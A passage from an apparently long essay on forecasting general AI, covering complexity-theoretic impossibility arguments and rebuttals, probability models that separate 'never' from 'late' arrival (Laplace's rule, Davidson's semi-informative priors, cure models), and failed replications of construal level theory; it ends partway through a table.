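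van Rooij and colleagues prove that this undemanding task is intractable by connecting it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone receives examples that pair a string of bits with a single bit. They also receive a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. They have to say which. Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable.

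Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it several times on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best one clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, and otherwise none does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, but that problem has no fast solution, so Ingenia's fast method cannot exist. The result depends on an unproven but widely believed conjecture, closely related to P ≠ NP, which holds that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

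Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built within "the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They add that real engineers must face a harder problem than Ingenia does, because their data is worse. They direct the argument mainly at companies that call AGI inevitable and close. Yet if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would be just as great an obstacle in 2200, since the number of steps would still grow too fast.

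### Whether the theorem covers human behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts the long-known result that no learning method can succeed on every distribution. But Ingenia needs a method that works on just one, the distribution of human behaviour. The proof works only if her method must also succeed on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and nobody has shown that these resemble anything people do.

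He tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs", which is possible because nothing in the mathematics refers to people. The same reasoning would then show that computers cannot learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a well-known collection, although they learned to do so in 2012. It would even rule out learning the trivial task of telling dark images from bright ones.

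Human behaviour, like photographs, is highly structured. For example, a person's chess moves nearly always obey the rules of chess. A learning method can use this structure if its built-in assumptions suit the data, as the design of some neural networks suits images. Guerzhoy compares ignoring this structure to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of its type are intractable in general, even though some have a special form that makes them easy.

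Van Rooij has stressed that the theorem covers only distributions from which a fast procedure can draw examples. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows many distributions that have nothing to do with people. One is the output of a cryptographic function, which is designed to look random to anyone who tries to learn it.

One possible defence of the theorem is that people can carry out cryptographic procedures with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes parts that cannot be learned. Guerzhoy replies that the procedure may be easy to learn if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody could learn to predict the result, but this has no interesting implications for intelligence. And if people only follow algorithms for which code already exists, a learner could find the code in its training data.

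These objections mean that the theorem does not prove general AI is intractable. They do not show that it is tractable, and Guerzhoy does not claim that they do. Van Rooij and colleagues' idealisations made Ingenia's problem easier than the real one in some respects but harder in at least one other, because they required her method to handle data that no real engineer will meet.

Evolution created human-level intelligence, which is another problem for anyone who says that creating it is intractable by any physical route. Guerzhoy points out that if P ≠ NP, such a person has to regard human beings as the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. This objection applies to the broader claim in the paper's abstract, that creating systems with human-like thought is inherently intractable, but not to the theorem itself, since evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour.

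Problems that are hard in general can be manageable in the cases people care about. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI and other advances already deliver most of the practical benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

### Predictions about what AI can do

Some of these arguments imply that AI systems will fail at particular tasks. Landgrebe and Smith predict in two chapter titles of their book that machines will not master human language or social interaction. They have also written that nobody can engineer a machine to look after young children in a playground or to answer a heckler with a witty retort. In late 2026, chatbots hold long conversations on almost any subject and can supply a retort on request, so on an ordinary reading the prediction about language has failed. No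 machine looks after children in playgrounds, but people who expect such machines later would also have predicted that none would exist yet.

Landgrebe and Smith made a more precise prediction in October 2026, that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) absent from their training material. Taken literally, this was false when they wrote it, because chatbots could already answer long messages, most of which are new. AI's mathematical results are a stronger test. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane. The model cannot have copied the disproof from its training material, because nobody had found one before.

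Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike the open-ended environments they have in mind. The distinction is fair, but it makes their prediction much narrower than the one they stated.

Landgrebe and Smith also distrust the tests on which AI systems score well, and some of their evidence is good. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, because models could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. But the flaws included tests that rejected correct solutions, which would have made the model look worse than it was. Landgrebe and Smith add that leading models scored only about 23% on a harder test built partly from private code. That figure dates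 from 2025, however, and AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They acknowledge that flawed tests cannot prove general AI impossible.

van Rooij and colleagues predicted that AI systems would keep making errors that nobody could contain, and that rigorous tests would always reveal how unlike people they are. Current systems do make strange errors. But Ingenia's program only had to choose suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance, and a chatbot does far better than that, since a random string of characters is almost never a sensible reply. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in trivially simple situations and expect failure as complexity grows. However, the theorem concerns only how quickly the difficulty grows. It does not tell anyone how complex a situation must be before learning becomes hopeless, so it cannot show that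 the trouble starts below human level.

A machine also does not have to resemble a person to do a person's work. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player but do not play the way people do. General AI could therefore arrive even if van Rooij and colleagues are right that AI systems will never behave much like people.

Computer-checked proofs do not refute Lucas and Penrose either. Such a proof shows that a formal system can reach the result, whereas their argument is about truths that a given system cannot prove. But the more mathematics AI systems can do, the less remains that would need a special human insight to explain it.

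Other claims have no observable consequences. Landgrebe and Smith hold that machines will never have a will or consciousness, because nobody can model either mathematically. No test result could refute this, since they could describe any behaviour as computation without a mind behind it. They may be right about consciousness. But someone who defines general AI as a machine that does nearly all human cognitive work could agree with them and still expect it by 2030, because that definition does not require consciousness.

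## The view that doubt about possibility belongs inside the forecast

Many people are unsure whether general AI will ever arrive. Someone might put the chance at 60%. According to the third view, this doubt should lower every probability the person gives for arrival by a particular date, whether 2040 or 2400. A single forecast then covers both whether and when general AI will arrive, because it gives the chance of arrival by each year and leaves the remaining probability for "never".

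### One formula for whether and when

Let p be the probability that the technology ever arrives. The probability that it arrives within t years is G(t) on the conditional timeline and F(t) on the unconditional timeline.

With probability p the technology arrives at some date, and the chance that it does so within t years is then G(t). With probability 1 − p it never arrives, and the chance is then zero. Adding the two cases gives:

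F(t) = p × G(t) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × G(t)

As t grows, G(t) approaches 1, so F(t) approaches p and never exceeds it. A forecaster whose p is 0.6 can't be more than 60% confident of arrival by any date, however distant.

Because p accounts for every reason a technology might never appear, it is usually lower than the probability that the technology is possible. For example, someone persuaded by Deutsch's argument may be certain that general AI is possible and still have a p below 1, because research might stop before anyone builds it. Landgrebe and Smith are sure that nobody can build general AI, so their p is zero, and so is F(t) for every date.

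### How doubt moves the median year

The effect on a median year is easiest to see if the technology, assuming it arrives at all, has the same chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet come. If m is the conditional median, then:

G(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

Suppose a forecaster has a conditional median of 20 years, which means a chance of about 3.4% each year, and a p of 0.6. The unconditional median is the time at which 0.6 × G(t) reaches 0.5, so G(t) must reach about 0.83. This happens when 2^(−t/20) = 1/6, which gives t = 20 × log₂ 6 ≈ 52 years. The forecaster's doubt has moved the median from 20 years to about 52, although they still expect the work to take about 20 years if it can succeed.

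With the same conditional median of 20 years, other values of p give these results:

| Probability that the technology ever arrives (p) | Unconditional median |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years |
| 0.9 | 23 years |
| 0.8 | 28 years |
| 0.7 | 36 years |
| 0.6 | 52 years |
| 0.55 | 69 years |
| 0.51 | 113 years |
| 0.5 or less | none |

A little doubt barely changes the median, but the median gets later quickly as p falls toward one half. Lowering p from 1 to 0.9 adds only three years, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.51 adds about sixty. These figures assume a constant yearly chance. But whatever the shape of G, there is no median year once p is below 0.5. Someone with a p of 0.45 who is asked for the year in which the probability reaches 50% should answer "never", even if they think the technology could well arrive within the decade.

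### A doubter who expects the technology sooner

A person who answers "never" to the 50% question may therefore expect more in the near future than a person who gives a date. Suppose a doubter has a p of 0.45 and a conditional median of 15 years. A believer has a p of 0.99 and a conditional median of 80 years. If each assumes a constant yearly chance, their probabilities of arrival within 15 years are:

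- doubter: 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 22%
- believer: 0.99 × (1 − 2^(−15/80)) ≈ 12%

The doubter's probability stays higher than the believer's for about 65 years. The doubter would say the chance will reach 10% in 5 years, and the believer would say 12. But the doubter would say it will never reach 50%, while the believer would say it will in 81 years.

The doubter's forecast gives a government more reason to prepare for general AI arriving within 15 years. An official who saw only the answers to the 50% question would probably conclude the opposite.

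### What years of failure do to p

If a technology has not arrived after t years of trying, p should fall. Its new value is:

p × (1 − G(t)) / (1 − p × G(t))

The top of the fraction is the probability that the technology hasn't arrived yet but eventually will. The bottom is the probability that it hasn't arrived yet, whether or not it ever will.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) studied this kind of reasoning in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, using a puzzle about a lost letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk and a 20% chance of being somewhere else. The desk has eight drawers, and if the letter is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone searches the drawers one by one and finds nothing.

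The letter can be treated as equally likely to be in any of ten places, eight of them drawers in the desk and two elsewhere. After seven drawers turn out to be empty, three places remain, and only one is a drawer. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 0.8 to 0.33, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 0.10 to 0.33. A searcher can therefore be right to become more hopeful about the next drawer and less hopeful about the desk.

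Few people work this out unaided. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students versions of the puzzle, some about the desk and some about waiting for a late bus. Only 12 saw that one chance falls while the other rises, and nobody calculated the right numbers. The researchers then described a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, to a new group of 54. A third got the numbers right, but none of those who did then solved the similar problem about the bus. The participants were students rather than professional forecasters, but the results suggest that anyone revising p after years of failure should do the calculation on paper.

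The chance of finding the letter in the next drawer rises because the searcher rules out each drawer after looking in it. Falk and colleagues also imagine an absent-minded professor who immediately forgets which drawers she has searched. If the letter is in the desk, each look always has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. After seven failures, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 61%, and the chance that her next look will find it has fallen from 10% to 7.6%.

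A constant yearly chance of inventing something works like the professor's search. If p starts at 60% and the conditional median is 20 years, forty years of failure lower p to 27% and the chance of invention in the next year from 2.0% to 0.9%. Suppose instead that the invention, if it ever comes, is equally likely to come in any of the next forty years and cannot come later. The conditional median is still 20 years. After thirty years of failure, p has fallen to 27%, but the chance of invention in the next year has risen from 1.5% to 2.7%.

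The effect of failure on near-term hopes depends on whether researchers are running out of places to look. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, includes a calculation in which they are. It assumes that general AI needs at least 10²¹ arithmetic operations, roughly the number needed to run a program as demanding as a human brain for two weeks. The upper end of the range is 10⁴¹, an estimate of all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution. The places to look are the twenty factors of ten between these figures. Davidson gave each a 4% chance of being where general AI appears and left 20% for the possibility that it needs more computation than evolution used.

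By 2020, the largest AI system had used enough computation to search 2.7 of the drawers. The chance for each remaining drawer therefore rose from 4% to about 4.5%, while the chance that the answer was anywhere in the range fell from 80% to about 78%. Davidson did not take the assumptions literally, but someone who did would have to become less confident that the answer was in the range as later systems used more computation without becoming general AI.

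Researchers may also have good reason to continue a search that never succeeds. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model a researcher who decides each period which of several projects to fund, when at most one can work. They show that if the search is worth starting, it is worth continuing until the innovation appears, and that with some probability it never will. Continued investment in general AI is therefore weak evidence that p is close to 1.

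### Why failure cannot separate "never" from "late"

By most definitions, seventy years of research have not yet produced general AI. (Chen and colleagues think it has arrived, so for them p, the probability that it is possible, is 1.) The absence could mean that p is small, or that p is large but general AI takes a long time to develop (a slow G).

Two hypothetical forecasters in 1956, the year a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, both give general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2026. The first gives it a 50% chance of ever arriving, with a median wait of 70 years if it does. The second is certain that it will arrive, with a median wait of 169 years. Both give a 75% chance that it won't arrive by 2026, so its failure to arrive is not evidence for one forecaster over the other, but their forecasts from then on differ. The first should now give general AI a 33% chance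 of ever arriving and a 17% chance of arriving within the next 70 years. The second is still certain that it will arrive and gives a 25% chance for the next 70 years.

Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when some patients relapse late and others never do. They use mixture cure models, which *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) traces to work by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952. In *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) give the share of patients who relapse by time t as F(t) = p × F₀(t), where p is the share who will ever relapse and F₀(t) is the share of that group who relapse by time t. The formula for forecasting a technology is the same, with arrival in place of relapse.

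A patient who is still well when a trial ends may be cured or may relapse the following year. To estimate the cured share reliably, researchers have to follow patients for longer than any relapse could take. A sign of long enough follow-up is that relapses become rare and then stop, which flattens the graph of patients who are still well. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues analyse a leukaemia trial that tracked relapses, deaths and failed treatment. Its graph covered about seven years and was flat for more than a year at the end. When they used only the first year of data, the graph was still falling and didn't show where it would level off.

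Estimates made too early can be badly wrong in either direction. Othus and colleagues, whose work the tutorial describes, fitted cure models to six cancer trials at an earlier and a later date. The early estimates of average survival were sometimes substantially higher or lower than the later ones, with no way to predict which.

A forecaster of general AI has much less evidence than these researchers. A trial has many patients, and the early relapses show how quickly relapses tend to happen. General AI has only one history, with no arrivals so far, so forecasters have no graph that could level off. They also don't know a date by which general AI would have arrived if it were ever going to.

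Past failures count against forecasts of quick success. Muehlhauser and Salamon, in a 2012 paper quoted in the online edition of Falk and colleagues' chapter, compared AI research to tossing a coin once a year, with an unknown chance that it lands on "AI". If the yearly chance were 10%, the probability of 56 years without AI would be only 0.3%, but such a long wait would be unsurprising if the chance were 1% or 0.0001%. The failures therefore do little to distinguish an expected wait of 200 years from one of two million years, which is for most purposes the same as "never".

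Doctors also use evidence besides the graph. The procedure that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend starts by asking specialists whether a cure is plausible for the disease at all. Forecasters similarly need evidence about p besides the number of years without success.

### Laplace's rule gives "never" no chance

Laplace's rule of succession, a well-known method for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, leaves out p. If people have tried something n times and failed every time, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1 / (n + 2) under this rule. Laplace assumed that each attempt has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first attempt, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

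If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, there have been seventy failures, and the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 72. The chance that the next z attempts all fail as well is:

(n + 1) / (n + z + 1)

After seventy years without success, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of general AI within the next 71 years, 93% within a thousand years and 99.3% within ten thousand. The chance of continued failure shrinks towards zero as the period gets longer, so the rule gives "never" a probability of zero. This is because the rule spreads probability evenly over all possible yearly chances of success between 0 and 1, which gives no weight to a chance of exactly zero. With any chance above zero, success comes eventually. So someone who uses the rule because they have no opinion about general AI has assumed that it will arrive.

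*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) corrects a different fault, which is that the rule's forecasts depend on the unit of time. Suppose a region has gone ten years without an earthquake. If the decade counts as one attempt, Laplace's rule gives a two-thirds chance that the next decade will be quiet too, but if each year counts as an attempt, the chance is only 11 in 21. In the corrected version, after T years without an event, the chance of another t years without one is 1 / (1 + t/T), whatever the unit of time. But that chance also shrinks to zero as t grows, so "never" still gets no probability. The gamma curves that researchers often fit to survey answers have the same limitation.

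Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace the fix for Laplace's rule to Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who argued in 1921 that a general law such as "every attempt fails" deserves some probability of its own. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a version in which the law starts with a probability of one half, and the other half is spread evenly over the possible success rates, as in Laplace's rule. After n failures, the probability of the law rises to (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten failures, Laplace's rule gives only a 50% chance that the next eleven attempts will also fail, while Haldane's version gives about 96%.

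For general AI, however, Haldane's version makes "never" too likely. After seventy failures, it gives a 98.6% probability that general AI will never arrive. Even with a starting probability of 20% for "never", the result would be 95%.

Laplace's even spread assigns far too high a probability to early success. It gives general AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and, as Davidson calculates, a 91% chance in the first ten. Seventy years of failure then look like strong evidence that general AI is impossible. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong post, illustrates the problem with the Gherkin, a London office tower. When builders finished it in 2003, the rule would have given it a 50% chance of collapsing within a year. A forecaster who sets aside some probability for "never" therefore also needs a sensible G.

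### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's report tries to supply a prior for when AGI will arrive. A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering the evidence in question. The report defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson calls his priors semi-informative because he bases them on general knowledge about research projects but no details of how AI works.

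His main change is to replace Laplace's 50% chance of success in the first year with a much lower one. If the first-year chance is 1/N, in his preferred version the yearly chance after n years of failure is 1 / (N + n). His central value for the first year is 1 in 300, which falls only to 1 in 364 after the 64 years of failure up to 2020. The first few decades without success barely change the forecast of someone who expected the work to be hard from the start.

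Davidson chose the range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals. One comparison was a list of eleven technologies that took a median of 75 years to complete. Because the list leaves out projects that never succeeded, it is evidence about G but not about p. A lower first-year chance also gives "never" no probability, because the technology still arrives eventually if research continues forever.

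For this reason Davidson added a separate hypothesis that AGI is impossible, which becomes more probable with every year of failure. He compared forecasts that gave this hypothesis no weight in 1956 with forecasts that gave it 20%:

| Chance of AGI in the first year | AGI by 2036, no weight on "impossible" | AGI by 2036, 20% initial weight | Probability of "impossible" by 2020, starting from 20% |
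|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1 in 50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 20 | 16% | 7.7% | 52% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

If a forecaster puts no weight on "impossible", a higher first-year chance always gives a higher chance of AGI by 2036. With 20% on "impossible", the chance by 2036 rises at first and then falls as the first-year chance increases. By 2020, a forecaster who thought AGI would be easy if it were possible should have begun to suspect it was impossible, while one who thought it would take centuries had little reason to change their mind. Davidson considers the large increases at the bottom of the table implausible, and takes them as a reason to reject first-year chances that high.

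A forecaster can also count the same doubt twice. Suppose the forecaster chose the first-year chance so that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within a century, and that figure already allowed for the possibility that AGI can't exist. Adding a 20% chance of impossibility would make the forecast too low. Davidson notes that the forecaster should then raise the first-year chance to compensate.

His overall forecast also includes versions that define an attempt as a given increase in research or computing power instead of a calendar year. These versions make AGI by 2036 more likely because he expected research and computing power to grow quickly. With an initial weight of 10% on AGI being impossible, his central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

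Davidson meant these numbers only as a starting point. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since heard only how much research and computing went into AI each year, and that AGI had not arrived. This person would not know that machines can now hold conversations and prove new theorems. Anyone who takes the progress since 2021 into account should expect AGI much sooner than the 8% suggests.

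### Whether there is any evidence for p

Critics can object that p is just a guess. History happens only once, so nobody can count how often general AI arrives or tell from years of failure whether p is small or G is slow. Davidson says he set his weights by intuition, including the 10% on impossibility. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post about his method, doubted that a "first trial" in AI research could have a sensible probability and called the approach "useless". Deutsch would reject G as well, since he thinks nobody can put a probability on future discoveries.

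Some of this disagreement is about what a probability is. In the experiment by Falk and colleagues, the letter was either in the desk or not, and the 80% described what the searcher knew. Many of the students refused to change the 80% as drawer after drawer turned out empty, apparently because they took it to be a fixed property of the desk. Similarly, p describes a forecaster's knowledge about general AI rather than a property of general AI, so it makes sense even though history happens only once.

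This reply is not enough by itself, because the searcher had a good reason to start at 80%, based on the assistant's past habits, and a forecaster needs a comparable basis for p. For general AI, the evidence includes the existence of the human brain, Deutsch's argument about universal computation, the arguments for impossibility, and progress in AI. For example, someone whose p was low because they doubted that a machine could ever produce original mathematics should have raised it when AI systems began to do so. Such evidence doesn't determine an exact value of p, but it makes some values hard to defend. Someone who accepts that a brain is a physical object, and has no particular argument against a machine that does the same work, would struggle to justify a p of 0.05.

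The evidence will differ for other technologies. Davidson says that if he applied his method to alchemists trying to turn lead into gold, he would start counting failures much earlier and might give impossibility a much higher probability from the start.

People who refuse to estimate p, the probability that the technology is possible, usually assume a value for it anyway. Anyone who presents a conditional timeline as a complete forecast has set p to 1, and so has anyone who uses Laplace's rule. An explicit guess of 0.8 may be poorly supported, but other people can see it, dispute it and replace it with their own.

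When the evidence is weak, a forecaster can also try a range of values for p. With a conditional median of 20 years, raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the chance of arrival within 15 years from 24% to 36% and brings the overall median forward from 52 years to 23. Someone unsure about p can therefore still give a useful estimate for the next 15 years, but should be wary of giving a median year.

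A harder problem is that nobody can ever check a probability of "never". The arrival of general AI would rule out "never", but no number of years without it could show that it would never come. One solution is to choose an end date, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it asked how likely AGI was before 2100. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues do something similar for studies that count deaths. Since no treatment makes anyone immortal, they take "cured" to mean that a patient's risk has become negligible after a long enough time. With an end date, people can eventually check the forecast, but the answers no longer distinguish someone who expects general AI in 2150 from someone who thinks it is impossible.

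## The view that a distant date expresses doubt about possibility

According to the fourth view, people who call general AI "a hundred years away" have seldom worked out a date. They have a general sense that it is remote, which leads them to give a late year when asked for a date and to say "probably not" when asked whether general AI will ever exist. They might be able to explain the difference between "late" and "never" and still base both answers on the same hunch.

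Some everyday speech fits this view. English speakers call an unlikely event a "remote possibility" and a likely one a "near certainty", as if probability were a kind of distance. People also name late dates when they are discouraged, as Wilbur Wright did when he told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years. Psychologists have studied whether people treat unlikely things as distant.

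### Construal level theory

Much of this research comes from construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to the theory, anything outside a person's direct experience is at some psychological distance from them. An event can be distant because it is far away in time or space, because it happens to a stranger, or because it is unlikely. For example, a job that someone has a 5% chance of getting is psychologically more distant than one they have a 95% chance of getting.

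The theory makes two main claims. The first is that people think about distant things more abstractly. A guest may think of a wedding next year as a celebration of a couple's love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there. The second is that people associate the four kinds of distance with each other, so an unlikely event seems to belong in a distant place or at a distant time. The second claim would connect late dates with "never".

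The evidence for counting likelihood as a distance comes mainly from seven experiments in *Seeing the Forest When Entry Is Unlikely* (Wakslak, Trope and colleagues, 2006). In one, 95 students imagined plans, such as a camping trip, that the weather forecast made either almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. They then sorted related objects, such as a tent, matches and a fishing pole, into groups. Students who thought the plans would probably not happen used fewer and broader groups, which the researchers took as a sign of more abstract thinking.

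### Wakslak's five experiments

Wakslak (2012), in *The where and when of likely and unlikely events*, tested the second claim more directly. In the first experiment, 28 students on the American East Coast read that 85% of pet cats have one protein in their blood and 15% have another. They had two friends with cats, one living about 3 miles away and the other about 3,000 miles away. One cat had each protein, and the students guessed which was which. Although where a friend lives has no bearing on a cat's blood, 71% of the students gave the rare protein to the distant cat.

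In the second experiment, 39 students imagined ten rounds of poker in which a player called Sam gets four of a kind in one round (odds of 1 in 4,165) and a single pair in another (1 in 2.36), and they guessed the round for each hand. Wakslak left out two students who named rounds after the tenth. Of the other 37, 68% put the rare hand later than the common one. The average guess was round 5.2 for the rare hand and round 3.5 for the common one.

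These averages don't quite fit the idea that people place unlikely events far in the future. If every round is equally likely, the average guess should be 5.5. The students' guesses for the rare hand averaged roughly that, and their guesses for the common hand were earlier. The earlier guesses may have been reasonable, because Sam would normally get about four pairs in ten rounds, with the first in round 2.3 on average, and students may have taken the question to be about the first pair.

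In another experiment, 51 students divided $100 between two boxers, one of whom had a 19 in 20 chance of winning. They put an average of $17.26 on the underdog if the fight was 3,000 miles away, and $10.08 if it was 3 miles away. In a separate experiment, 72 business students on the West Coast imagined someone being dealt a card in a casino and answered questions about whether it would be an ace. Wakslak combined their answers into a nine-point scale of expectation, and the average was 3.8 for a casino on the East Coast and 3.1 for one nearby. It made no difference whether an ace would win money, lose money or do neither, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

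The remaining experiment tested whether distance in time changes how likely an event seems. Fifty-two people read about a man who would rent a house either the next day or in a year's time, and who was considering insurance. Some read that a surprisingly large percentage of people who buy such insurance collect money on it, and others that a very small percentage do. They then estimated the chance that something covered by the insurance would happen to him:

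| What participants read | Renting tomorrow | Renting in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A large percentage collect | 59% | 42% |
| A very small percentage collect | 15% | 29% |

Distance therefore made the likely event seem less likely and the unlikely event seem more likely. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Wakslak's explanation is that likely events seem to fit near times and unlikely events distant ones.

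A simpler explanation is that people rely less on the odds they have read when an event is far away. Their estimates then move towards the middle, as they did in the table. The bets on the boxers also moved towards an even split, and the casino ratings towards the middle of the scale. Under either explanation, these results do not show that distance makes everything seem less likely. If general AI worked like the insurance example, thinking of it as distant would lower a believer's estimate but raise a doubter's.

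### Whether abstract thinking lowers probability estimates

Wakslak and Trope (2009), in *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates*, found an effect that would fit the fourth view better. They used several methods to prompt participants to think either abstractly or concretely, then asked them to judge how likely various events were. Participants who were thinking abstractly gave lower probabilities, even when the task that prompted this thinking was unrelated to the events.

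A late date could lead to doubt because a technology that is decades away has no price, factory or working design to picture. People therefore think about it abstractly, and may then judge it less likely to exist at all. Someone with a detailed design in mind should find the technology more believable, just as people tend to find an outcome more likely after explaining how it could happen.

Experts may respond differently from other people. Lermer, Streicher and colleagues (2016) followed up this work in *Thinking concretely increases the perceived likelihood of risks*, studying risk estimates by both professional risk managers and lay people. According to barfblog's *Estimating risk*, changing how lay people thought could make their estimates of both small and large probabilities more accurate. Concrete thinking also seemed to help the managers with common events, but abstract thinking did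 not improve their estimates of extremely unlikely ones.

### Attempts to repeat the experiments

Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the theory's main results. *Subjective Likelihood and the Construal Level of Future Events* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2020) repeated two of the 2006 experiments in Sweden, with 115 and 120 participants instead of the original 20 and 34. In one, participants watched a film of a woman folding paper and drawing shapes, and pressed a key whenever one meaningful action ended and another began. Before the film, they learned that they had either a 5% or a 95% chance of doing the task themselves.

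In the original experiment, the 5% group divided the film into about 15 actions and the 95% group into about 49, which fits the idea that people think about unlikely events in broader terms. In the Swedish version the averages were 6.8 and 6.1, a small difference in the opposite direction. The other experiment, on recognising objects in obscured pictures, showed no effect either. Calderon and colleagues also noticed that five of the seven earlier results on likelihood were only just statistically significant, which can happen when researchers publish their successes and leave out their failures.

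A much larger test followed. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, combined results from 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of everyday actions. For example, locking a door could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The researchers varied one kind of distance for each participant:

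- **Time.** Participants imagined doing the actions tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined next year chose 9.4 abstract descriptions out of 19, and the others chose 9.1. This is a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study of 32 people.
- **Likelihood.** Participants imagined helping a friend who had either a 5% or a 95% chance of needing to move house. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.
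- **Space.** Participants imagined living in a nearby or a distant city. The difference was 0.04, also indistinguishable from zero.
- **Social distance.** Participants imagined someone like or unlike themselves. The result went against the theory, apparently because the abstract descriptions sounded more flattering and people preferred to flatter those who resembled them.

Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) had already concluded from a statistical analysis that there was no credible evidence for the theory's effects, and predicted that the large study would find none. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference summary, describes a separate project in which researchers repeated 20 randomly selected studies with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

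The theory still has defenders. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the 78-laboratory study, objects that many participants were inattentive, some did not answer in their native language, and some translations changed the meaning. It also reports a new experiment in which distance in time did affect abstraction. Inattention seems unlikely to explain the failure, because the results barely changed when Calderon and colleagues excluded the 17% of participants who failed a comprehension check. A positive result for time also would not show that likelihood works the same way. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary on the 78-laboratory study, also questions its design and measurement but focuses more on how psychologists should revise a theory as evidence accumulates.

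These failures mainly affect the first claim, that people think about distant things abstractly. Neither of Calderon's projects tested whether people place unlikely events at distant times. According to the 2020 paper, people might make this association even if an event's likelihood doesn't affect how abstractly they think about it.

But the evidence for that association is also weak. Wakslak's samples were small, and in both the poker and boxing experiments, chance alone would produce a result that strong nearly 5% of the time. In the casino experiment, she dropped four participants with unusual answers after finding that two questions meant to measure the same thing did not correlate significantly. The idea that people associate "unlikely" with "far off" is still plausible, but construal level theory now gives little reason to believe it.

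### From poker hands to general AI

Even a solid result about poker hands might not apply to forecasts of general AI. Most of Wakslak's participants were students with no special knowledge of the events and no reason to care about them, while an AI researcher who has spent years on the subject can draw on more than a feeling of distance. The participants also knew the odds, or at least whether an event was common or rare. Nobody knows the odds of general AI, which could make forecasters rely more on a general feeling, so it is hard to say whether the effect would be weaker or stronger.

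The distances in time also differed, with a maximum of one year in Wakslak's experiments, and every event was clearly possible. People know that four of a kind can happen in poker, so someone who places that hand late in the evening is not expressing doubt about whether it can occur.

A further difficulty is that unlikely things do take longer. The psychologist Howard Rachlin and his colleagues suggested in 1991 that people think of an uncertain outcome as a gamble they can repeat. Someone with a 1 in 10 chance of winning on each turn of a slot machine waits ten turns on average, and someone with a 1 in 100 chance waits a hundred. A rare win is therefore likely to take a long time, even though its chance is the same on every turn. Inventing a technology may be similar. With a 5% chance of success each year, the average wait is 20 years, and with a 0.5% chance it is 200.

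A late date can also go with a high probability of "never" for good reasons. Suppose a forecaster is certain that general AI is possible but thinks there is a 0.2% chance each year that research will stop for good, perhaps because of a war or a ban. The forecaster's other answers then depend on the yearly chance of success:

| Yearly chance of success | Conditional median | Probability of never |
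|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 years | 4% |
| 0.5% | 99 years | 29% |

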